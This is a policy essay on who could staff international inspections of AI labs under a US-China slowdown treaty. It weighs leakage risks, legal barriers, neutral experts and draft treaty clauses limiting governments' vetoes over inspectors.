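The host's strongest objection is that a foreign inspector may take home what she learns. Choussat and Khoja reply that her government could already get most of what she would learn. Researchers move between labs, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems, and spies can bribe employees or hack the network. Choussat and Khoja expect that even a lab with tighter security would have great trouble keeping out a determined state.

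Many secrets probably do leak, but how quickly they leak also matters to a company in a race. If a new training method would normally reach a rival in 12 months and an inspector would pass it on in one, the lab loses 11 months of its advantage by admitting her. If the method would have leaked in two months anyway, the lab loses one month. Nobody seems to have published good estimates of how long such secrets last, so the size of this loss is hard to estimate.

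An inspector could also see more than a spy and would risk less. She would have permission to read the whole codebase, and her job would be to report to her own government, whereas a spy might get one team's files and go to prison for it. If the inspector had the immunity that chemical weapons inspectors have, the host could not arrest her. American labs already employ Chinese nationals, whom Choussat and Khoja mention as possible targets for bribery or coercion, but those employees do not work for Beijing.

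A lab would find it harder to protect its training methods from inspectors than its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Weights are extremely valuable, but nobody could memorise them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, and photographing them from a screen at 2,500 bytes a picture would take 400 million photographs. A lab could therefore protect its weights fairly well by keeping inspectors' devices away from its computers and watching its network traffic. These measures would not protect a clever training method, which an inspector may be able to explain to a colleague at home in ten minutes.

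A slowdown would make stolen methods less useful while both sides obeyed it. A Chinese lab that learned a better way to train models could not legally use it for a forbidden training run, and American inspectors would be there to notice if it tried. But if the agreement collapsed, the country that had learned more would be better placed to race.

On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, that is, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The accusations can support either side of this argument. If they are correct, rivals can learn a lot without entering a building. But distillation copies how a model behaves, and inspectors would see what it doesn't reveal, such as the code and the failed experiments. The accusations also make it harder for an American president to defend letting Chinese inspectors in. Chinese officials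 still came to New York for a negotiating session less than two weeks later.

Chow reports that former American officials supported the AI talks partly because the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Beijing would surely expect American inspectors to learn more than Washington could from talks.

### Missile bases and AI labs

Choussat and Khoja's last premise is that American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases for more than two decades. They therefore think Americans and Chinese could check work logs in Shenzhen and Silicon Valley. The history does show that bitter rivals can admit each other's nationals and keep doing so through serious political crises.

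But those inspectors did a much narrower job. Counting warheads under close escort reveals little about how to build one. An AI inspector would have to understand the work well enough to tell a forbidden experiment from a permitted one, and would then probably also understand what made the experiment valuable.

The resident monitors at Votkinsk are a closer precedent, because lab inspectors would also stay for months. START I let the host country reject a proposed monitor for any reason. Lab inspectors would see far more than those monitors did, so both governments would probably demand a veto at least as broad.

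Some labs also do military work. Singer describes American AI companies as central to promoting US national security, and says that companies such as Anthropic are helping the government adopt advanced AI. A Chinese inspector with access to a company's internal messages could come across that work. The company could move it to a building closed to inspectors, but it could also hide forbidden research there.

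### Laws that stand in the way

American export rules have long treated showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even when it happens inside the United States. Letting the person read a screen or hear an explanation is enough. Showing documents to a Chinese inspector in San Francisco could therefore require the same kind of licence as sending them to Beijing, depending on how the Commerce Department had classified them. Much of a lab's code may not be controlled, but detailed information about advanced chips often is.

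Congress has been stricter about the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. A law passed in December 2024 barred most Chinese citizens from the laboratories' non-public areas starting in April 2025, unless the government granted a waiver. The law does not cover private AI companies, but it suggests how Congress might react to a proposal to let Chinese officials read those companies' code.

China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology and gives officials wide discretion over what counts as secret. An engineer at a Chinese lab could break the law by answering an American inspector's question without Beijing's approval. Chinese officials dealt with a similar problem in the audit inspections by handing over the papers themselves and attending interviews. Letting officials read the records first would be riskier at an AI lab, which could delete or rewrite its logs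 during the delay, than in an audit, where last year's files are already fixed.

China may also be unwilling to send its best people abroad. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets there. The inspectors China would most want in American labs would come from the same fairly small group. Some of them might also receive attractive job offers while working in the United States.

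Both governments could change these laws or write exceptions into them. But if Congress copied its 1998 law on chemical weapons inspectors, the President could still reject almost any capable Chinese inspector on economic grounds.

### Starting without China

Because of these obstacles, an AI inspectorate might well begin among the United States and its allies. Some American proposals for AI governance already take that approach. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), for example, describes a group led by the United States and its allies that would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and use its control over chips to influence countries outside the group. Leicht expects slowing to begin with American companies, which would first agree on a standard and a way of checking it, probably with independent evaluators inside the labs. The US government would then put this into law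 and "eventually internationalize the approach".

Allies would find it easier to accept one another's inspectors. Many already share intelligence, and a British inspector in San Francisco would worry the FBI much less than a Chinese one. Before dealing with a hostile host, the inspectorate could also use inspections among allies to learn how many people a lab inspection needs and which records are worth reading.

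The main drawback of starting with allies is that nobody would inspect Chinese labs. American companies would slow down without knowing whether their Chinese competitors were doing the same, which is the problem that whole-lab inspection was meant to solve. It could also be harder to add China later, because by the time Beijing considered joining, Americans and their allies would hold the senior posts and would have written the procedures. Iraq objected strongly to the number of Americans in UNSCOM, and China would have a better argument, since it would be joining voluntarily and has some of the world's best AI labs.

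### Four ways to staff the inspections

The two countries could also reduce the risk by changing who inspects, or how much inspectors see.

| Inspectors | What the host risks | What the other side could believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each other's nationals | Its methods go straight to its main rival | Nearly everything the inspectors report about labs they enter |
| Third-country nationals | Its methods reach another country, and perhaps its rival from there | A clean report, if it trusts the inspectors' skill and independence |
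| Mixed teams | The same as with each other's nationals, unless those members see less | Findings that its own nationals helped to make |
| People who see only filtered data | Little, if the filter works | That the data fit the rules, if nobody has falsified them |

Each government would find reports from its own nationals the most convincing. If American inspectors reported that a Chinese lab was obeying the rules, Washington would have little reason to suspect bias, though it might still worry about labs they had not found. The host would also risk losing the most secrets to these inspectors, so it would have the strongest temptation to reject the most capable ones.

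Third-country inspectors would alarm the host less, but they could still take a job with its rival afterwards. Much of what an inspector would read in a Chinese lab is in Chinese, so the team would need people who understand both the language and advanced AI research, which is a rare combination. Translation software could help with messages, but less with a nervous answer in an interview. If only a dozen suitable people came from other countries, a government could seriously weaken the inspections by rejecting four of them.

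In a mixed team, members could have different levels of access. A Singaporean inspector might read the code and messages in a Chinese lab. Her American colleague would see only the computing records, but he could sit in on interviews and ask her to look into anything odd. He would not see the lab's methods, but he would know that someone had followed up his questions. ABACC and the IAEA keep a similar check on each other. But the American would have to rely on his colleague's account of the code, which his government might not trust.

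Inspectors who see only filtered data might receive the total number of chips in use, the length of each large training run, and warnings from monitoring software. If a lab declared 50,000 chips but used enough electricity for 80,000, the inspectors would have a reason to ask for more information. A host would accept this limited access much more easily. Its refusal of a particular inspector would also matter less, because many competent engineers could check such figures.

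But someone has to build the filter, and a state could try to defeat it. Choussat and Khoja respond to sceptics who warn that a government could fake the work its chips appeared to be doing or extract secret keys from the hardware. Singer calls the science of verifying AI agreements "nascent". Filtered data would probably reveal a very large forbidden training run more easily than it would show what a small team of researchers was trying to do.

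Filtered data and mixed teams would work best together. Inspectors could start with the totals and see the underlying records only if they found a discrepancy, and a team member from a third country could read the most sensitive ones. Like Brazil's compromise over the covered centrifuges at Resende, this would give inspectors less certainty than full access but require much less of the host.

### Who would count as neutral?

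The case for third-country inspectors depends on there being enough neutral experts. According to Huxiu, seven or eight of the top 20 models in a public ranking in September 2026 came from China and American models held the first six places, so at least 13 of the 20 came from these two countries. Most people who can judge whether a training run breaks a rule learned to do so at companies that carry out such runs, so the experts are probably concentrated in the same two countries.

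Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty in this field. A Canadian who spent eight years at an American lab may still own shares in it, and a Malaysian who trained in Beijing may hope to return. Suppose 200 people had the necessary skills and 150 of them were American or Chinese. If half of the other 50 had worked for an American or Chinese lab, a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave 25 candidates from other countries, and either government could still object to any of them.

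The two governments would probably disagree about experts from other countries too. China might regard British, Canadian and Japanese inspectors as effectively American, and the United States might regard Russian inspectors as effectively Chinese. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this argument by letting allies of the accuser and the accused join challenge inspections, but it can draw on experts from many more countries than an AI inspectorate could.

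An inspectorate could get more neutral experts by training people from other countries for several years and paying them enough to stay. It could also bar inspectors from working for an AI company for some time after they leave, though it would have to compensate them. Neither measure would help much if the two countries wanted inspections within months.

A less ambitious approach would be to balance the inspectors' biases. If a team had one inspector whom China trusted and one whom the United States trusted, both governments could believe a finding that both inspectors had signed, even if neither inspector was neutral. The team would need a procedure for disagreements, because if it could report only what both inspectors accepted, either one could block an unfavorable finding.

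### When acceptance looks more or less likely

The published record doesn't support putting a probability on any of this. It does suggest some things to watch for.

Both governments would be more likely to accept each other's nationals if they came to see AI itself as the threat. A frightening accident in a Chinese lab might persuade Beijing more than any American argument. It would also help if American labs had already worked with independent evaluators for a few years, because inspectors would then be joining a system that companies knew how to run. Brazil and Argentina visited each other's enrichment plants several years before they signed an inspection treaty. Washington and Beijing could try something smaller, such as letting a few of each other's experts watch a safety test on a model that was already public. The host would risk almost nothing, and both sides would learn whether they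 could agree on which experts to admit.

A clear penalty for refusing could also help. China opened its auditors' files when its companies were about to lose their American stock listings. Access to chips may offer less leverage, because the United States is moving towards tighter restrictions. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes American policy as divided between bargaining with China over such controls and enforcing them strictly. The United States could offer chips in return for inspections only if it were willing to bargain, and China would have to want the chips. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the advanced chips it was allowed to buy.

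The two countries would be less likely to accept each other's nationals if one pulled clearly ahead, since it would have more to lose from opening its labs, or if the labs took on more military work. New accusations of theft would also make acceptance less likely, particularly if they involved someone who had entered a lab with official permission. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs seem likely to take up much of their time.

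## Rules that could limit vetoes in an AI inspectorate

An AI treaty would have to settle what happens when a government rejects an inspector. Two published drafts each cover the approval of challenge inspectors in a few lines, and both give the inspected government a veto.

### Two approvals for every team

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban large training runs and create an international agency to enforce the ban. The drafters say they are not policymakers, do not know international law well, and guessed at many of their numbers.

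Under *Article X* of the draft, a member that suspects another of dangerous AI work can ask for a challenge inspection. If a majority of the agency's 15-member council agrees, the host must give access within 24 hours. The inspectors are agency officials whom both the host and the requesting government have approved. This is sensible because each government would find it harder to dismiss a report by people it had approved. But the article sets no deadline for approving inspectors, lists no grounds for rejecting them, and provides no procedure if the two governments approve none of the same people.

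Suppose the agency has 60 officials, and the United States and China each approve 30. The two lists could be identical or have nobody in common. If the governments chose at random, about 15 officials would be on both lists, but each government would probably reject the people it expected to favour the other. The lists are certain to share six inspectors only if the approvals add up to at least 66, for example 33 each. With fewer approvals, the agency might have no team to send, even if the host grants access within 24 hours as the treaty requires.

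The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would help if governments had to agree on them before any dispute. The draft does not say whether a government can withdraw its approval once someone has requested an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of the problem by giving the accusing government no say over the team, so only the accused government can reject inspectors.

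*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, keeps the double approval almost word for word. Its council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to a challenge inspection. China could therefore block an inspection of a Chinese lab before anyone had picked a team. The veto over inspectors would matter more in other countries. If the United States and China agreed to inspect a data centre in a third country, that country's government could still reject every proposed inspector.

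Scher and colleagues also leave much of the checking to the two powers. Each would run its own verification effort, and a technical body would share everything it learned with both. The two governments would interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, and might place their own auditors inside high-risk organisations. The article on these auditors has no rule on whether a host could refuse one. Washington and Beijing would presumably have to rely on the threat of retaliation to deter refusals, as Washington and Moscow did.

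### Inspectors and assessors

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes two jobs that the draft treaties treat as one. Inspectors would walk through a data centre and check that the building and equipment matched what the host had declared. Because they would use only their senses, they would learn little beyond what they came to check, which is the layout, the number of chips and how the chips were connected. Assessors would examine code, data or models inside a tightly controlled facility.

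Assessors are much more worrying for the host because nobody can wipe a person's memory. Harack and colleagues suggest that the host agree in advance to what an assessor sees, and that she report only a yes or no on each question. She might also have to agree not to work for any government or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case she might live in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations.

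Millions of AI chips already exist, too many for people to inspect often. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors check a data centre's hardware at the start, check it again after repairs or a challenge, and make random visits. Equipment would do most of the routine monitoring.

A single rule on refusals would be a poor fit for an inspectorate that both counts chips and reads code. A host has little reason to fear an inspector who counts chips but good reason to fear one who reads code. START I made a similar distinction when it limited objections to visiting inspectors but let each side freely reject proposed resident monitors.

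### Ten possible clauses

The numbers in these sample clauses are illustrations.

| Rule | Sample clause | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed causes | A state may refuse an inspector only for a criminal charge or conviction, an earlier expulsion or a breach of inspection rules. | START I and New START |
| Tacit acceptance | An inspector counts as accepted after 14 days unless the state objects. | Additional Protocol and Chemical Weapons Convention, with longer deadlines |
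| Yearly cap | A state may refuse at most three inspectors a year. | None |
| Minimum for each skill | A state must always accept at least eight inspectors with each listed skill. | Partial: the Convention requires a "sufficient" number overall |
| No removal after notice | A state may not object to a team member once the agency has announced the inspection. | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Advance visas | A state must issue a two-year visa within seven days of accepting an inspector. Without one, she counts as refused. | The Convention for the visas, none for the counting rule |
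| No team without the excluded nationality | If a state bars a nationality, the agency sends nobody and reports a violation. | UNSCOM's practice in Iraq |
| Automatic consequences | If too few specialists can enter for 30 days, the site must switch off its AI chips. | None for refusals of inspectors |
| Equal replacement | A refusal takes effect only after the state accepts someone with the same skill. | Partial: the Convention delays an objection by 30 days |
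| Lasting equipment | The agency's monitoring equipment keeps running even if the state refuses its inspectors. | Partial: START I gave a right to install equipment |

### Which reasons should count?

A list of allowed grounds for rejecting inspectors would have made Iran's removals of French and German inspectors in 2023 a clear breach. But START I's grounds would not cover an AI lab's main fear, that an inspector will take its methods to a competitor. A treaty could reasonably add recent work for a rival AI company to the list. Governments would also want to add national security, but a host could use that to reject almost anyone who understood the work.

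One compromise would let a host reject an inspector on security grounds only if it showed its evidence to a small panel within ten days. None of the inspection systems compared earlier has such a panel. The host might be unwilling to use it because, as Harack and colleagues point out, revealing intelligence can expose how a government obtained it. A government with good evidence that an inspector was a spy might have to choose between admitting her and endangering its source.

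### Deadlines, notices and visas

Treating a state's silence as acceptance would have changed little in the best-known disputes, because Iran rejected inspectors openly and Syria withheld a visa. A short deadline is more useful against a government that rejects one candidate after another. With a 14-day limit, four refusals in a row would take at most eight weeks, compared with up to a year under the Additional Protocol.

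According to the New START annex hosted by NTI, each side had an even shorter deadline of ten days to object to the types of aircraft that would carry inspectors, after which the types counted as agreed. Checking a person's background takes longer. A security service with 60 names and 14 days might advise its government to reject everyone it had not finished checking. The agency could reduce this risk by sending names early. The American commentary on START I, hosted by FAS, mentions a separate agreement to exchange the first lists before the treaty came into force.

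A rule against removing inspectors after notice of an inspection matters more for software than for missiles, because a lab could delete or rewrite files in the hours the agency took to find a substitute. Such a rule would have stopped Iran from cancelling an inspector's designation at Natanz in 2019. But an explosives alarm had gone off that day, and if it was genuine, Iran had good reason to keep her out of the plant. The rule would therefore need a safety exception that let the host hold back one inspector while her colleagues went in. The treaty would also need other rules, because a host could still reject inspectors months before any notice. If both the host and the accusing state had to approve inspectors, the rule would have to bind the accusing state too.

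The Chemical Weapons Convention already required two-year visas when Syria shut out the OPCW's lead expert, so repeating that requirement in an AI treaty would not be enough. The sample clause adds that an accepted inspector without a visa counts as refused. Under this rule, Syria could not have claimed to accept the team while keeping its leader out. It would also cover a government that issued visas and later cancelled them, as the United States did to Russian inspectors in 2023.

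Inspectors with valid visas can still be delayed in reaching a site. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires the host to let a team into the country immediately, but then allows up to 36 hours to bring it to the inspection area. That delay may be acceptable when inspectors are looking for traces of an underground explosion, but an AI lab could hide or remove a lot of evidence in that time. This is a good reason to station some inspectors nearby permanently.

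### Caps, minimums and replacements

A cap of three refusals a year would have blocked most of the refusals in Iran's letter of January 2007, which barred 38 inspectors Iran had previously accepted. It would have been much less effective against the eight removals reported in September 2023. Iran could have removed three inspectors that month, three more in January 2024 and the last two in January 2025. Governments might also treat the cap as an allowance and use all of it every year. Limiting the number of people a state is refusing at any one time would avoid the yearly reset, but it would not stop the state from refusing the best inspectors.

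Requiring a state to accept a minimum number of inspectors with each skill deals with that problem. If the IAEA's core group for Iran had about 24 members, as the reported figures suggest, and Iran had been required to accept at least 20, Iran could have removed only about four. The IAEA could have shown a breach by counting the inspectors Iran still accepted, without having to prove that inspections had suffered.

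Someone would have to decide who has which skill. A host might argue that a recent graduate was an expert in training large models, while the agency might define a skill so narrowly that only its favourite inspectors had it. It would help if both sides agreed on tests before any dispute. New START had a modest skill requirement, as at least two members of each team had to speak the host's language. But that duty fell on the country sending the team, and language is easier to test than judgement about an AI experiment.

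Under an equal replacement rule, the lead expert would have kept the right to enter until Syria accepted an equally qualified substitute. This would have tested Syria's promise in 2022 to accept any other qualified expert, and Syria would have gained nothing by stalling. However, even an equally skilled substitute would have lacked the lead expert's memory of 20 earlier visits. The rule would also be hard to accept for a host that honestly believes an inspector is a spy, since the host would have to keep admitting her while the agency looked for someone else. A treaty could let the host restrict the inspector to checking hardware in the meantime.

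### Making refusal costly

When Iraq barred American inspectors, UNSCOM refused to send teams without them. It could hold out because Iraq faced sanctions and possible air strikes. A clause requiring the same response in every country could do more harm than good. Under such a clause, a government that wanted no inspections would only have to bar one nationality. If the IAEA had stopped inspecting Iran when Iran removed French and German inspectors in September 2023, it would have lost track of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

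An AI treaty could make a halt in inspections expensive for the host by requiring computing to halt too. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website already requires chips to be turned off if the agency cannot be sufficiently sure that nobody is using them for banned work. That provision does not mention refused inspectors, but a treaty could treat a shortage of specialists as one such case. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 advanced chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a site with 50,000 of them would have nearly $1.6 billion of hardware sitting idle.

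The IAEA's Board took almost nine months to ask Iran to reverse its 2023 removal of inspectors. An automatic penalty could take effect after 30 days with no vote needed, so other governments would not have to accuse a powerful member. The American law on Chinese auditors worked somewhat like this, since consecutive adverse findings would have led to trading bans. But American authorities could enforce those bans themselves. A government that refused inspectors might also refuse to switch off its chips, and the agency would need people or equipment at the site to confirm that they were off.

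Harack and colleagues discuss chips that need permission from a licensing system to run at full capability. If the agency could withhold the next licence, it could penalise a host without the host's cooperation. But outsiders could then limit the host's computers, which the host might consider a serious military weakness. Spreading the licensing power among several parties would reduce the risk of one of them misusing it. Building such controls into new chips would take at least a few years, and many older chips would lack them.

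Monitoring equipment can do some of the inspectors' work while governments argue about whom to admit. Under START I, the inspecting side could install its own equipment, including television cameras, and keep spare parts at the missile factories it was allowed to monitor, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*. The book's draft treaty would allow tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and monitoring devices on the chips in a data centre. The agency could also rerun some of a lab's declared computing jobs at its own facility to check the declarations. An expert whom the host would not admit might still work on those reruns if the host let her see the data.

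Monitoring equipment would have been only a partial substitute for inspectors in Iraq in 1997, because some of UNSCOM's cameras were covered or tampered with. Tampering would at least give the agency something definite to report. The host might also object to the equipment. The test-ban protocol limits such disputes by having members approve a list of equipment in advance. The host may refuse only items that are not on the list, lack certification or do not fit the inspection's mandate. Even good equipment can more easily replace inspectors who count chips than those who assess research.

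### Would governments sign?

Governments may refuse to join a treaty that takes away their right to veto inspectors freely. American officials said in 1981 that this right had helped persuade states to accept nuclear safeguards.

START I shows that this barrier is not absolute. The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, yet they gave up most of their right to reject visiting inspectors. A government willing to ban its own largest training runs would already be conceding far more than a veto over inspectors. It might still want to keep the veto as an easy precaution, especially if it expected the treaty to break down.

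A realistic AI treaty would probably follow START I, which limited each side's right to object to inspectors but let it freely veto proposed resident monitors. Governments would have only a limited right to object to hardware inspectors, but could freely reject proposed assessors as long as they accepted enough of them. Once a government had accepted an assessor, it would need a listed cause to remove her.

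Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose, and they suggest building up to it in stages. The rules on inspectors could also be introduced in stages. Governments might first agree to reject hardware inspectors only for listed causes, then agree to minimum numbers of assessors after a few years without the theft of anything important.

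### A package for 60 inspectors

In the earlier invented example, an agency has 60 inspectors, nine of whom are specialists, and each team needs two specialists. A state refuses two nationalities, which excludes five specialists and cuts the number of possible teams from four to two.

Suppose the treaty instead requires the state to keep at least eight specialists who can enter the country. It may refuse proposed specialists without giving a reason as long as it stays above that number, but it needs a listed cause to refuse anyone else or to remove a specialist it has accepted. It must answer within 14 days and issue visas in advance, and it cannot remove anyone from an announced team. If its refusals or missing visas keep the number below eight for 30 days, the site must switch off its chips. The table compares the effect of this minimum with other rules, assuming the state excludes as many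 of the five specialists as it can.

| Rule on specialists | Specialists who can enter | Possible teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free veto | 4 | 2 |
| Cap of three refusals a year, first year | 6 | 3 |
| The same cap, second year | 4 | 2 |
| Minimum of eight | 8 | 4 |
| Listed causes only | 9 | 4 |

The minimum restores both lost teams while still letting the state exclude one specialist it particularly distrusts. The yearly cap only postpones the loss. Requiring a listed cause for every refusal would keep all nine specialists, assuming none of the five had a criminal record or had been expelled. However, it is the rule governments would be least likely to accept for people who read code.

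The minimum also largely solves the problem of double approval. If the host and the accuser must each accept at least eight of the nine specialists, at least seven will be acceptable to both, enough for three teams. With a free veto, each might accept only four, and there might be no specialist whom both accept.

Under this arrangement, if one of the eight resigned, the agency could field only three teams, and the state would fall below the minimum without having refused anyone else. The treaty would therefore have to excuse shortages the state did not cause, and the agency would need to train more than nine specialists. None of these rules would help at a secret site, or force a government to admit inspectors if it had decided to leave the treaty.

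### Tenure and quotas when skills date quickly

An AI inspector's knowledge could go out of date unusually fast. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 2,200 (3⁷) over seven years, the OPCW's normal tenure limit. A training run that needed 20,000 chips when an inspector joined might need only nine of the same chips, running for the same length of time, when she left.

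The need for short inspector terms depends on what the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues would ban most of the research that makes training more efficient, so methods would probably change more slowly. An inspector who remembered a lab's old projects would then be especially valuable. The ban would also put some researchers out of work, and the agency could hire them. A treaty that merely slowed AI development would need more people with recent experience at a leading lab, and they would be harder to recruit.

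Short terms are also hard to combine with bans on later employment. A researcher who served for three years and then had to stay out of AI for two would be away from the field for five. Few good researchers would accept that without very high pay. Harack and colleagues suggest showing assessors the most sensitive material early and giving them less sensitive work afterwards. The agency could count that later period towards the employment ban.

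Renewable three-year terms, with a practical test before each renewal, would probably work better than a fixed limit. Inspectors who kept their skills up to date could stay and build knowledge of particular labs. But an inspector might soften her reports if governments decided whether to renew her contract, so the agency should make that decision.

National quotas could make the agency less vulnerable to refusals by nationality, but only if they were very strict. If no country could supply more than two of the nine specialists, a state that refused two nationalities could still exclude four, leaving enough for only two teams, no better than in the original example. With a limit of one specialist per country, seven would remain, enough for three teams, but the agency would have to find top experts from nine countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000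 researchers and that probably only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. Many of those are presumably American or Chinese, so a strict quota could force the agency to turn away better candidates. A minimum of eight accepted specialists would preserve all four teams without restricting whom the agency hires.
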